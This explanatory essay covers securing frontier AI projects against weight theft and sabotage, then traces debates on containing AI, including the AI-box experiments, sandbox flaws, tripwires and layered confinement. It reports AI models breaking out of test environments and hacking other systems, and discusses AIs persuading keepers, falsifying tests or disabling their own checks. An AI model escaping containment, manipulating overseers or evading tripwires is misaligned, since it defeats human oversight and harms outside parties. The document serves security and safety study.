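# Protecting AI development against theft and sabotage, and limiting the damage of a breach

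## What an AI project has to protect, and two kinds of loss

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models write software, answer expert questions and carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. Building one takes a lot of money, hardware and specialist knowledge, and gives the developer files, methods and machines that other people may want to copy or damage. Protecting AI development means guarding all of these. It also means keeping the models within the limits their developers set, because the models can act on computer systems themselves.

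Much of the work of protecting an AI project is ordinary computer security, the kind banks and hospitals practise. But anyone who obtains a stolen frontier model can use it against people who never dealt with the developer. Here a breach means any failure of a protective boundary, whether an outsider gets in, an insider misuses legitimate access to take something out, or an AI system acts outside its limits.

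### The assets

Security researchers have paid most attention to a model's weights, the numbers, learned in training, that determine how the model behaves. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, focuses on them because they embody the data, methods and computing power that went into training. The computing power reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights doesn't have to repeat the training, and needs only the computing power to run the model and a description of its architecture (the layout of the network), which the weights themselves may reveal. RAND put the running cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), or about five dollars for 750,000 words. But the weights of a frontier model fill terabytes, which makes them hard to move unnoticed.

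Algorithmic insights, meaning knowledge of how to train or run models better, lack the bulk of model weights. Some of the most valuable can be explained in a short conversation, and they are held in code, documents and the heads of many employees. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the term to include training recipes, techniques for improving a finished model and ways of running it more cheaply. Between 2012 and 2023, such advances halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Stolen weights give the thief one usable model at once, while a stolen insight can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. But only a thief with chips, data and engineers can use an insight, and some stop being an advantage within weeks because others discover them too.

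Training data are less secret, since developers collect much of them from public sources or buy them from suppliers. The greater worry is tampering. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) names data poisoning, which means planting corrupted material in the data a model learns from, among the threats to advanced systems. The remaining assets are the computing facilities and the running systems, which include the services customers use and the AI agents that do a developer's internal work. The value of these assets depends mostly on their working properly.

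### What theft, sabotage and escape violate

Security engineers distinguish three aims. Confidentiality means only authorised people can read or copy something. Integrity means nobody has altered it without authority, and availability means it works when its users need it.

Theft violates confidentiality. A developer whose model weights are stolen still has its own copy and may not notice that anyone else has one. Sabotage is deliberate damage to a project's data, models, equipment or results. It violates integrity when someone poisons the training data, and availability when someone disables a data centre.

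A model's escape is harder to classify. A model that copies its own weights to an outside computer violates confidentiality, as a human thief would. If it instead breaks into another organisation's network, it may expose none of its developer's secrets. It has still violated the integrity of the controls around it, but most of the damage is to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the other organisation's systems. A developer that lists only its own assets will leave that damage out.

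RAND's work has concentrated on confidentiality. The 2024 report, which introduced a five-level scale of protection against theft, sets aside integrity and availability, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues discuss them only where they matter for keeping insights secret. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) covers both exfiltration, the unauthorised copying of weights out of a protected system, and sabotage of a company's internal AI research. It treats the two separately and says that either a rogue employee or a rogue AI system could cause both.

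### Loss to the project and harm outside it

Loss to the project is what the developer itself loses in a breach: money, lead time, secrets and working systems. This loss is limited, because a developer cannot lose more than its project is worth. Even if a court ordered the company to compensate every victim, the company could pay no more than it owns. The developer also has an obvious motive to prevent this kind of loss.

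The loss from stolen weights also shrinks with time. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) equates the value of stealing a model with the cost of training an equally capable one, and estimates that this cost falls about fourfold a year as methods and chips improve. At that rate, stealing a model that cost $100 million to train would save a thief $25 million a year later and about $6 million the year after. The developer may lose more than the thief saves, since a rival with a copy can take its customers, but that loss shrinks too, because few customers will pay for an old model once better ones are on sale.

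Harm outside the project is harm to people and organisations other than the developer. Its size does not depend on the project's value. A model that cost $100 million might help someone do billions of dollars' worth of damage, or none. The developer also has less motive to prevent this harm than to prevent its own losses, because others suffer most of the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) observes that AI developers currently bear only some of the potential costs of the risks they create.

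The company's loss and the public's can even move in opposite directions. If a valuable training method leaks, its originator suffers commercially, while the public may gain from cheaper and better products or suffer from more dangerous ones. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this balance highly contested, and it surely depends on the method. The public is more likely to benefit from the leak of a technique that improves medical reasoning than from the leak of one that makes weapons easier to build. The size of a company's loss is therefore a poor guide to how much everyone else should worry.

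### One set of weights, three departures

A laboratory that has spent $100 million training a model might lose the same file of weights in three ways. A competitor or a criminal group could steal it, or a misaligned system, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, could copy itself out. In the table, "outbound limits" means controls on how much data may leave a protected system and where it may go.

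| Who takes the weights | Who loses | Does the loss shrink as newer models appear? | Can anyone undo it? | What would have mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A competitor | Mainly the developer, in customers and lead time | Yes, quickly | Partly: a court can award damages or forbid use of the copy | Fewer people with access to the weights; outbound limits |
| A criminal group | Mainly the group's victims | Only as victims' defences improve; the copy stays as capable as before | No: police may seize some copies and miss others | The same barriers, plus leaving dangerous material out of the training data |
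| A misaligned system | Anyone the escaped copy affects, perhaps including the developer | Not dependably: newer models may help to find the copy, but it can go on acting | Only if people find and shut down every copy | Narrow permissions for the model, monitoring of its actions, outbound limits |

Limits on outbound data appear in the rows for the competitor and the misaligned system. They should also be listed as a barrier to criminals, since several terabytes must cross the same boundary in all three cases. Staff vetting may stop a competitor from recruiting an accomplice, but it doesn't protect against a model that already runs inside the laboratory.

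The entries on undoing the loss follow from how easily people can copy files. Bengio and colleagues make this point about open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. A hosting site can remove the file, but anyone who kept a copy still has it, and stolen weights are at least as hard to recall.

The cost of running a stolen model gives the outside world some protection, though it deters some thieves more than others. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* argues that a thief who wanted to use a model on the scale of today's leading services could spend far more running it than the developer spent training it. That should deter a competitor with millions of customers to serve, but at the prices RAND quoted, it would hardly deter a gang that wants a few thousand fraudulent letters. A misaligned copy would also need computing power, which it would have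 to buy, steal or persuade somebody to supply.

The cases discussed here may not have happened. Bengio and colleagues report no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025.

### Why a stolen model may run without its safeguards

The criminal group's copy is dangerous partly because it may do things that the developer's service refuses to do. Some safeguards are programs separate from the model's weights, so a thief who copies only the weights does not get them. For example, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes classifiers that check the inputs and outputs of the company's generally released models in real time and block prohibited activity such as writing malware. The developer also cannot watch how the thief uses the model or close the thief's account.

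Other safeguards are in the weights, because the developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests. Whoever holds the weights can weaken those refusals with further training. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) reported that researchers had found no safety training that withstood this, and that removing the refusals was cheap. Developers have since tried to make models more resistant. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which removing harmful material before training prevented such tampering ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards, though it may reduce useful abilities. OpenAI also reported that deliberately corrupted versions of its open-weight gpt-oss models stayed below its thresholds for high capability. That result concerns what a model knows, and limiting this seems to give more durable protection than training refusals, because further training cannot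 uncover knowledge that the model never acquired. A developer that wants to sell a model with expert knowledge of biology or computer security can make less use of this approach.

Thieves may also have less incentive than a company to avoid causing harm. A criminal group that already operates in secret has little to lose from the lawsuits, lost customers and damaged reputation that a company risks when it releases a harmful product.

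### Two senses of escape

People use the word "escape" for two events. In the first, the model copies its weights to an outside computer, and the copy runs where the developer has no control over it. In the second, the weights stay where they are, but the model acts on outside systems through an internet connection, someone else's password or a flaw in the software meant to confine it. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, reported an example of the second kind in July 2026, when OpenAI's systems broke out of a testing environment and hacked into another AI company. Anthropic also lists the theft of weights and its models "hacking out" of its systems as separate risks.

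The developer's options depend on which of these has happened. If the weights are still in place, the developer can stop the model. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions a separate case in which OpenAI paused an unreleased model that had left its sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Pausing a model ends its activity but doesn't repair what it has already done to other people's systems. Pausing the original also has no effect on a copy running elsewhere.

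The preventive measures differ as well. A cap on outgoing data can stop terabytes of weights from leaving but still let through the few lines of text a model needs to attack another computer. Blocking all unapproved outgoing connections addresses both dangers, and Anthropic does this by default on its computing clusters. But an approved connection can still carry an attack, so the developer also has to monitor how the model uses it.

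### Why a developer's own interest may buy too little protection

Suppose a breach would cost a developer $300 million and everyone else $1.2 billion. A security measure costs $10 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a breach by two percentage points. On average, the measure saves the developer 2 per cent of $300 million, or $6 million a year, which is less than it costs. Counting everyone's losses, it saves 2 per cent of $1.5 billion, or $30 million a year, which is three times what it costs.

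*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) states the general case. Let *p* be the probability of a breach, *L* the firm's own loss and *e* the harm to outsiders as a multiple of *L*. The firm weighs an expected loss of *pL*, while society as a whole bears (1 + *e*)*pL*. In the example above, *e* is 4. The paper models companies that use AI in their business, rather than laboratories guarding weights, but the same gap exists whenever *e* is greater than zero and the firm does not have to pay for the harm to outsiders.

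Firms also affect each other's security. Attackers deterred by one company's stronger defences may target its neighbour instead, and they may use a poorly defended company to get into others. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concludes that where security systems depend on one another, firms that invest without coordination will probably spend far less than is efficient.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers already have commercial and reputational reasons to protect their intellectual property, that several have published security commitments, and that many have the money and skill to carry them out. But it also points out that companies are racing each other and security takes time, so a firm that expects its rivals to skimp on security has reason to do the same.

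The commercial argument seems to me-too products and customer lists what it is to weights: good as far as the owner's loss goes.

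## Early arguments over whether a self-improving AI could be contained, 1998 to 2021

In December 1998, long before any company had a frontier model to guard, Brian Atkins asked fellow members of the Extropians mailing list whether they had discussed how to securely contain a superintelligent AI, meaning one that far exceeds human ability. The list was an email forum for people who hoped technology would free humans from limits such as ageing. Many members seemed to believe that such an AI would break out no matter what its makers did, but Atkins thought this far-fetched.

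After the first replies, Atkins described the arrangement he had in mind. A large corporation would build an AI to help it defeat its rivals. It would keep the AI in a physically secure room with no connection to the internet or to other computers, and the people who dealt with the AI would follow very strict procedures. Atkins thought this would contain the AI unless it made some wild discovery in physics.

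### The objections of 1998

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became a research fellow at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit group working on AI, gave four reasons for doubting that a self-improving AI could be contained. First, even careful software has flaws. Sun Microsystems had announced a hole in its Java programming language, which Yudkowsky described as designed for nothing but security. Second, the AI might manipulate its keepers. Human brains evolved to resist manipulation by other humans, and he expected a mind that fully understood them to find weaknesses no human had exploited. Third, the AI would need only one person to create an opening. Fourth, even perfect software runs on physical chips, which might be vulnerable. Code-breakers had already attacked hardened chips by using radiation to cause errors in their arithmetic, and an AI might discover other physical effects it could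 use.

His remaining objection was that the sandbox would slow the AI down. Java ran about ten times slower than C++, a language with fewer protections, and running it on simulated hardware for extra security would make the slowdown a thousandfold. Less scrupulous groups would then probably have an AI ten years earlier. Barring the AI from networked computing would slow it by a further factor of thousands or millions. He estimated that, at the current rate of progress, nobody could run hundreds of superintelligent AIs in such a sandbox on a single computer until about 2070.

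Billy Brown, another member, listed six reasons of his own. Nobody had ever perfectly contained even human-written programs. A superintelligent AI would be harder to contain because it would run on faster machines and more complex software, and it would be a better programmer than any human hacker. Its keepers would have to talk to it to learn what it was like, so it could persuade them, bribe them or give them valuable programs containing hidden seeds of itself. It could ask a court to recognise it as a person enslaved by the company, and it could win over reporters. Brown had thought of all this in 15 minutes, and he wondered what something with an IQ of 1,000 would come up with.

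When Atkins described his sealed room, Brown asked what the corporation would have the AI do inside it. Somebody would run the AI's programs on computers outside, even if no human could understand them, or build the machines it designed, or follow its political advice. Brown allowed that a "merely Transhuman" AI, one above human ability but short of superintelligence, might produce something useful, but he expected anything from a superintelligence to be a trap.

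### Software flaws, physical effects and cost

The objection about flawed software requires the least capability from the AI. For *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), James Babcock, János Kramár and Roman Yampolskiy searched a public database of security flaws. They checked major products that isolate programs from the rest of a computer, and every one had had critical flaws discovered within the past two years. Since people could find those flaws, an AI with the skill of a good human specialist might find the next one. The OpenAI systems that broke out of a testing environment in July 2026 did not need to be superintelligent to do so.

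But this objection proves less than Brown wanted. A single flaw is enough to defeat a container with only one barrier. If the AI has to find a separate flaw in each of several different kinds of barrier, and a failed attempt alerts someone, it can find one flaw and still be contained.

The physical objection requires more intelligence for some effects than for others. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, cite a demonstration in which a script of the kind that runs in web browsers corrupted a computer's memory through a hardware fault. Human researchers discovered that effect, and a fairly weak system could read about it. Futurists have also imagined an AI that sets off unknown physical effects through its choice of computations. That would take a better understanding of physics than humans have, and Atkins had made an exception for it from the start.

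Yudkowsky's estimate of the delay no longer holds. A thousandfold slowdown is about ten doublings of computer speed, so his ten-year delay assumed a doubling every year. The slowdown itself then shrank as processors gained features that let one computer run a second, separate operating system efficiently. By 2017, Babcock and colleagues could class this kind of isolation among the measures that add little burden. A developer can also link many machines inside a single data centre, so a ban on outside connections doesn't confine an AI to one computer. Yudkowsky's point about rivals has held up much better. Babcock and colleagues expect that a developer in a race would fall behind if it adopted the most burdensome measures, and this is true however capable the AI is.

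### Seed AI and the obsolete container

An AI held in a sealed room might change while the room stays the same. Yudkowsky expected the first dangerous system to be a seed AI, a program designed to improve its own design repeatedly. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), his near-book-length work for the Singularity Institute, described a loop in which a better mind produces a better design, which produces a better mind. He thought a very fast rise was the most likely outcome and advised designers to plan for a "hard takeoff", in which a system reaches superintelligence within weeks or hours.

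Builders choose a container's strength to suit the AI they have tested. If the AI became far more skilled overnight, those test results would no longer apply to it, and the container would be obsolete.

Yudkowsky thought that cautious engineers should assume nobody can restrain an AI by force, just as the designer of a toll bridge should assume ten times the expected traffic, most of it in fifteen-ton trucks. Safety therefore had to come from the AI's own goals. "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost," he wrote, where "Friendly" means benefiting humans and not harming them. He considered an unfriendly superhuman AI probably a total loss for humanity, even if it was kept in a basement with no internet access and only a text terminal. He asked readers to accept this for the moment and did not argue for it there.

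Yet the same work recommends a mechanical safeguard for every self-improving program, however primitive. If a program normally makes 1,000 improvements to itself in a day, it should stop improving itself and alert the programmers once it has made 50,000 that no programmer has approved. If the count still reaches 51,000, it should save its state and shut down. The program should check the count at every improvement, because a lot could happen in an hour. Yudkowsky called this a makeshift. It would miss a takeoff that consisted of a few very large improvements, and the program might delete the counter as a bug. He did not trust containment to hold a superintelligence, but he saw some use in a mechanism for stopping a program before it became one.

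The seed AI argument depends on the system improving quickly and without its keepers noticing. In *Catching Treacherous Turn*, Alexey Turchin (2021) doubts that a confined system could easily do both. Until it is superintelligent, it can use only self-improvement methods that it is able to invent and, if it wants to conceal them, that observers would not notice. Building a model of itself, for example, would more than double its use of computing power, which somebody could measure. If improvement is gradual, developers also have time to test each version and strengthen the container. They may still be surprised when a system passes human ability and new plans become possible.

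### The AI-box experiments

The 1998 objection that an AI could persuade people to release it was the easiest to test without an AI, and in 2002 Yudkowsky tested it with a game in which he played the AI himself. He kept meeting people who proposed sealing an AI in hardware with one text channel to its programmers, who would let it out once it convinced them it was safe. These people could not imagine anything an AI might say that would make them release it against their will, and Yudkowsky wanted the game to show that they were wrong.

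The two players talk in a private online chat for at least two hours. The gatekeeper may resist by any means, including illogic and dropping out of character, but has to keep talking. The player in the AI's role may not offer money or anything else of value outside the game. The AI wins only if the gatekeeper voluntarily decides to let it out, so tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words doesn't count. Within the story, the AI player decides the result of every test, and if the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI supplies one. If the AI stays in, its player pays the gatekeeper an agreed sum. Yudkowsky wrote most of these rules after the first two games, in which the players had agreed only on secrecy and the two-hour minimum. He says he followed the restrictions on the AI player in both games.

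Nathan Russell played the gatekeeper in March 2002 with $10 at stake, and David McFadzean played it in July with $20 at stake. Both let the AI out. The wiki article *AI-box experiment* quotes Yudkowsky as saying that he later played three more games for high stakes, won one, lost two and then stopped. His page of rules lists only the first two games.

Yudkowsky kept the transcripts of the games secret so that readers could not tell themselves they would have resisted the particular argument he used. Hal Finney, another list member, suggested a partial remedy in which outsiders would question the gatekeeper in public beforehand, so that everyone could see how firm the gatekeeper's commitment was. Yudkowsky promised to propose this the next time.

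A single sincere release would refute the claim that nobody could persuade a determined gatekeeper, but the secrecy around the games makes it impossible to judge whether any release was sincere. A gatekeeper with $10 at stake might release an imaginary AI because the story was interesting, or because he wanted people to take the danger seriously. The games also cannot show how often persuasion works. Even if the five players had been a random sample, three wins in five would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. They were not, since Yudkowsky's stated policy was to play only against people who advocated boxing and said they could not imagine being persuaded. He called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

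Babcock and colleagues report that other people have won as the AI. Others have lost. In *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating*, a player describes losing to a gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting. One commenter said they would have answered every offer with the same refusal for two hours. Another said they would have told a real AI that its argument sounded plausible, then slept on it and asked other people. That would not work in the game, because the gatekeeper may not consult friends and the AI player can declare that a requested week has already passed. Yudkowsky listed games against a committee as a variant others could try.

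Humans played the AI in all these games, so an AI with only a human's skill at argument might sometimes persuade a lone guard. A game between humans cannot test the stronger claim that a sufficiently intelligent AI could persuade anybody through a text terminal. But the risk that a lone guard could be persuaded already gives a developer reason to require several people to agree before anyone loosens a restriction, and to give the people who talk to the AI no power to release it.

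Colin Hales, also on the list, objected that an AI able to understand its jailer well enough to argue its way out would not have been contained to begin with. Yudkowsky mostly agreed, though he expected people to propose sealing a whole laboratory, or training the AI with outside exposure and then boxing it. Frontier models were developed in roughly the second way. They learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so they know a good deal about people before any guard speaks to them.

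### What may come out of the box

A developer could prevent persuasion by letting nothing out. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) gives the example of a machine in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, and points out that its owners would forgo its benefits. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Yampolskiy quotes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), considered a completely leakproof system "impossible, or at least pointless". Any practical proposal therefore has to let something through, and its proponents have to answer Brown's objection that the AI could escape through its useful output.

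Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom looked for a middle course in *Thinking inside the box* (2012). They examined an "oracle AI", which acts on the world only by answering questions, and concluded that it might be safer than an AI that is free to act but would still be potentially dangerous.

Among the strictest measures in their 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues include limiting an AI to a small number of yes-or-no questions and shuffling its answers before anyone sees them. Twenty yes-or-no answers carry at most 20 bits of information, about as much as four letters of the alphabet, which is too little for an extended argument. But the AI could still mislead people with a single bit, for example by falsely answering "yes" when asked whether a drug is safe to give to a million people.

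So a narrow channel protects the guards from being persuaded, while Brown's objection concerns what people do with the answer. His objection is strongest when nobody can check the answer, and weak when checking is much easier than finding it. For example, anyone can check a number's proposed factors by multiplying them, whoever supplied them. Most of what a corporation would pay for, such as a business strategy or a large program, is much harder to check. Humans can check more of a weaker system's work, which may be why Brown made his exception for an AI that was merely transhuman.

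### A proof about arbitrary programs

Alfonseca and colleagues tried to settle the question mathematically in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*. They defined a function, Harm(*R*, *D*), that decides whether running a program *R* on an input *D* will harm humans, and proved that no algorithm can compute it correctly for every program and input.

The argument rests on Alan Turing's proof that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever finish running. For any harmless program *T*, one can write a program *R* that first runs *T* and then, if *T* finishes, does something harmful. *R* causes harm exactly when *T* finishes. A procedure that always computed Harm correctly could therefore determine whether any *T* finishes, which Turing showed to be impossible. Because their container has to detect harm before it can prevent it, Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that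 containment is incomputable too.

Yampolskiy is pessimistic about confinement, but he notes in *On Controllability of AI* that the proof covers only arbitrary programs. A checker that fails on some programs may still succeed on the one a developer wants to run. A checker can also reject every program it cannot clear, so a container that used it would hold back some harmless programs but would not have to release a harmful one. This would make the container less useful, and clearing a program as complicated as a modern AI may be more than anyone can do. The proof does not depend on how intelligent a program is. It applies to payroll software as much as to a superintelligence, so it cannot show that superintelligence makes containment fail.

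### Containment as test equipment

Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy set a more modest goal for containing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that performs about as well as humans at most mental tasks. They agree that a container is not a long-term solution, but want one to hold an AGI while researchers test it and work on more lasting kinds of safety, such as teaching the AI what humans value and designing it not to resist correction.

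Testing such a system may be dangerous. Babcock and colleagues illustrate this with an AI whose only goal is a high score in the video game Super Mario Bros. Human players have found bugs that let them set the score to 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647, the largest number that fits in the space for it. An AI that exploited the same bugs might find that a further flaw, in the software running the game, allowed a higher score still. It would then be acting on the server, without any hostility to humans and perhaps without knowing that humans exist. The researchers can't learn whether the AI would do this until they run it, which may expose them to the danger they are testing for.

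Their 2016 paper lists what a container should guarantee:

- It blocks every unintended way for information to get in or out, including radio interference and deleted files left on a disk.
- It protects logs and debugging information, so that researchers see what the AI actually computed.
- It supports reliable tripwires, automatic checks that stop the AI when something looks wrong and that the AI can neither remove nor inspect in detail.
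- It lets researchers repeat a run exactly, so that they can study odd behaviour.
- It allows them to restore the hardware to a clean state after a test.
- It keeps separate tests from passing information to one another.

Atkins's sealed room meets only part of the first requirement. Disconnecting a computer from the internet removes some escape routes, but it does not stop an AI from altering the record of its own test. No software available in 2016 met all six requirements, though Babcock and colleagues believed that developers could build a suitable container mostly from existing parts. Several of the requirements matter even for quite weak systems. An AI that recognises a test can falsify the result without leaving the box, and the developer may then let it out.

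Jaan Tallinn, who later helped to fund the 2017 guidelines, had already called for work on tripwires in remarks recorded by GiveWell (2011), a charity evaluator. Babcock and colleagues distinguished tripwires that look for signs in the AI's reasoning, such as a plan to deceive its developers, from those that look only for technical events, such as code running where it shouldn't. They recommended work on the technical kind because nobody in 2017 knew how a future AI would represent its plans. They also foresaw that developers might grow tired of false alarms and switch the tripwire off.

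How much protection a laboratory will accept depends on what it thinks it has built. Babcock and colleagues call containment "light" when it is about as much trouble to use as a software library, "medium" when it noticeably slows the work, and "heavy" when it severely limits what the AI can do. They doubt that light measures would hold a superintelligence, but recommend them to groups that do not yet have an AGI and might create one before they notice. I think this is the most practical part of the proposal, because a light measure that researchers leave switched on can catch an accident that a stricter one would miss if they didn't use it.

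The guidelines also present a more hopeful view of the staff than Yudkowsky does. Only a few people need direct contact with the AI, so a laboratory can screen and train them. But those few would face very clever trickery, and one of them might release the AI deliberately for ideological reasons. A working prototype would also attract spies. The laboratory could keep books on psychology and computer security away from the AI, but that conflicts with the plan to teach it human values, because information about people's preferences may also help it manipulate them.

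### Layers, and a limited number of uses

Turchin gathered more than 50 ideas for confining AI and arranged them in layers, like the defences of a nuclear power station. The innermost layer is a design that fails safely. The next limits the AI's abilities and includes circuit breakers that stop it if it turns against its owners. Another layer isolates the AI from the outside world, and the outermost is meant to stop an AI that has already escaped. Turchin relies mainly on preventing unlimited self-improvement, just as reactor operators put most of their effort into keeping the chain reaction steady because the concrete shell would do little against a nuclear explosion. He thinks the layers together could give a relatively high probability of containing a human-level AI, but does not expect them to contain a superintelligence.

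That difference follows from how layers combine. If each of four barriers fails one time in ten, and the failures are independent, all four fail together one time in 10,000. But barriers often share a weakness, and in the worst case four are no better than one. One careless administrator may be able to disable several of them, and an AI skilled enough to defeat one may be able to defeat the rest. Superintelligence would be a shared cause of failure for all of them, whereas a weaker system might be good at finding software flaws but poor at deceiving people.

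Turchin's circuit breakers depend on detecting what Bostrom called the treacherous turn, the moment when an AI begins to work against its owners. An AI cannot hide its thoughts before it has decided to hide them, so the decision should be visible for a short time. That time might be as short as a millisecond, and people could use it only if they could read the AI's reasoning, which most neural networks do not allow. Some failures also involve no decision to hide anything, such as when an AI injures someone because it has misunderstood an instruction.

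Turchin expects any confinement to fail eventually, so he would also ration the use of a powerful AI. If each use carries a probability *p* of disaster, the chance of getting through *n* uses safely is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a risk of 1 in 10,000 per question, the chance of no disaster is about 90 per cent over a thousand questions, 37 per cent over ten thousand, and almost zero over a hundred thousand. A company that sells millions of answers cannot ration them in this way. Turchin suggests using the AI once to write a narrower program, such as one that searches for life-extending drugs, then running only that program. Someone would still have to check that the program was what it appeared to be, as Brown had warned in 1998.

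## Early arguments for guarding the project itself, 2000 to 2022

Containing an AI does not stop a person from copying it and running it elsewhere. The 1998 exchange about containment dealt mostly with the danger that the AI would escape. Over the next two decades, people who expected a self-improving AI also began to consider who might try to break in. How much secrecy they wanted depended largely on what they thought a carelessly made copy would do.

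### An open project that expected opposition

*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) described how a movement of volunteers might build a seed AI by 2010. Yudkowsky wanted the Singularity, the creation of an intelligence greater than any human's, to come soon because he feared that weapons based on molecular nanotechnology would otherwise wipe out humanity first. He thought a true mind was too complex for any single project with a realistic budget, so the core software would be open source, for anyone to read, use and improve. He argued that brilliant ideas would attract more programmers to an open project, whereas each one drains the resources of a closed project.

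The plan therefore made public much of what later writers wanted to protect. Yudkowsky published his design ideas and asked in return that nobody use a patent to stop the project from using work based on them. He dreaded that someone would patent an algorithm that a seed AI needed, since a US patent lasts 20 years and he had only ten. He wrote that anyone bright enough to build part of his AI without his help was bright enough to "do their own navigation", so he was not worried about other people releasing inferior versions.

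He did expect interference. He thought public hostility might lead governments to restrict AI research, and he wanted the project to fight such rules or, if it lost, evade them. He said it should keep backups in several offshore locations, so that nobody could stop it from taking its information to Australia or China if it had to move, and should be able to turn into an anonymous network whose members sent in encrypted code. He had already dropped the idea of running the final program across the internet, mainly because that would give regulators and protesters a tempting target. The project would quietly rent a supercomputer instead. His only advice about opponents who might break the law was that the project should work where the police would not "look the other way".

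Most of these precautions protect availability by letting the work continue if someone tries to shut it down. One protects integrity. If anonymous programmers overseas wrote parts of the software, the project would digitally sign each version it approved so that users could recognise a corrupted copy.

After the Singularity Institute opened in July 2000, Yudkowsky wrote in a note added to the plan that the Institute did not currently intend to work in the open and that a private team would design the seed AI. His main reason was a better understanding of seed AI, which suggested that the work might need fewer people and less money, and he did not mention theft. The open-source plan would remain a fallback if the work proved harder than he hoped.

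### The 2009 exchange about theft

In November 2009, members of the web forum Less Wrong collected questions for Yudkowsky in a thread called *Less Wrong Q&A with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. One member, MichaelGR, asked about a danger he had first written about in 2007. He thought that after a few more breakthroughs, governments and other powerful organisations would notice that AGI was close. They could spy on the researchers, steal the code when it was almost ready and launch it without the care the researchers would have taken. He asked what the Institute was doing about this.

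Michael Vassar, the Institute's president, strongly disagreed that powerful organisations would notice AGI just because it was nearly ready. He said that earlier scientific breakthroughs had not attracted such attention. Copying a human brain into a computer might, because it would probably require a huge engineering project after the science was finished, but with AGI the science was the whole project. Vassar also thought that people seldom steal abstract ideas, and that more often an inventor cannot get anyone to adopt them. Apple and Microsoft took ideas that Xerox had left unused for years.

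Another member, Johnicholas, called the fear of having one's ideas stolen a "crank trope", typical of people with worthless theories. He thought the Institute was far more likely to be slower than the rest of the world. RobQ, who worked in computer security, replied that foreign governments and ordinary criminals broke into American companies every day.

These two were talking about different victims. RobQ's companies had something thieves already knew was valuable, while an amateur with an untested theory usually doesn't. Johnicholas still wanted people to weigh the danger of theft against the danger that a secretive group would cut itself off from outside ideas and fall behind.

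MichaelGR compared AGI with nuclear weapons. He said that if a group was building something that could overthrow every power structure in the world, he would be surprised if nobody tried to spy on it, sabotage it or kill its members. A member called alyssavance answered that governments would first have to believe that such an AI was possible, and then that this small institute could build it where so many others had failed. Alyssavance added that powerful organisations often overlook important things, giving the example that Warren Buffett and Ted Turner had needed to start their own organisation to deal with poorly guarded nuclear weapons in Russia. MichaelGR thought it inconsistent to call AGI the most important thing in the world and expect nobody to bother with it.

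The imagined thief has a spy agency's budget and understands AGI well enough to want it but not well enough to fear it. Nick Tarleton asked why such a thief would not already have a bigger and less careful project of its own. One possible answer is that stealing costs less than building. Another is that an organisation may only learn what AGI is worth by seeing somebody else's system work.

Being overlooked may well have protected a small non-profit, but it cannot protect a company that sells its AI and advertises what the AI can do. This protection also ends once a project visibly succeeds, which is when a theft would do the most harm.

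At that point the people would be in danger along with the code. A government or company with a stolen copy might need the inventor to explain it, and might detain the inventor to get that help or to deny it to others. Neither encryption nor a locked server room protects against this. A project can reduce the danger by making sure no single person is indispensable, but then more people know how the system works, and any of them could leak it.

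Yudkowsky answered 30 of the questions on video, but not MichaelGR's. By then he had moved far from the open plan of 1999, as his reply to another question made clear. According to the *Transcription of Eliezer's January 2010 video Q&A*, he thought that if the understanding needed to build a safe AI spread widely enough, someone would use it to throw together a much simpler AI that destroyed the world. He therefore thought it had to stay within a group small enough to contain no defector. If each member had a 1 per cent chance of defecting, a group of ten would have a 90 per cent chance of having no defector, and a group of 300 only about 5 per cent. He was already withholding results, and said he would rather not talk about most of the real progress he had made.

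The same answers help to explain the change. When he began, Yudkowsky wanted any sort of AI as quickly as possible and did not realise that making it friendly would be a problem, so anyone who copied the design would have been helping. He later came to believe that a hastily built AI would kill everybody, which made copying dangerous because anyone with the design might build such an AI.

### Grades for closure and operational security

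In November 2017, Yudkowsky wrote *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* for a researcher who had asked him what a good project would look like. Staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as the Singularity Institute was by then called, wanted to release it for years but never managed a revision they were happy with, and in 2022 they published it nearly unchanged. Yudkowsky believed that no existing project deserved the help of a researcher who wanted to serve the common good. To deserve it, a project would need trustworthy people in command, a credible commitment to everyone's good, and the resources to stay at least a year ahead of less cautious rivals. Its members would have to expect that making an AGI safe would be extremely difficult, and at least one of them would have to be able to invent new ways to make it safe.

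He set grades for the two remaining qualities, which concern secrets. "Closure" is the organisation's ability to keep its work within a trustworthy group, so that members do not publish it just because researchers normally do. "Opsec", short for operational security, is its ability to stop outsiders from taking the code, or enough information to recreate it within about a year.

| Grade | Closure | Operational security |
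|---|---|---|
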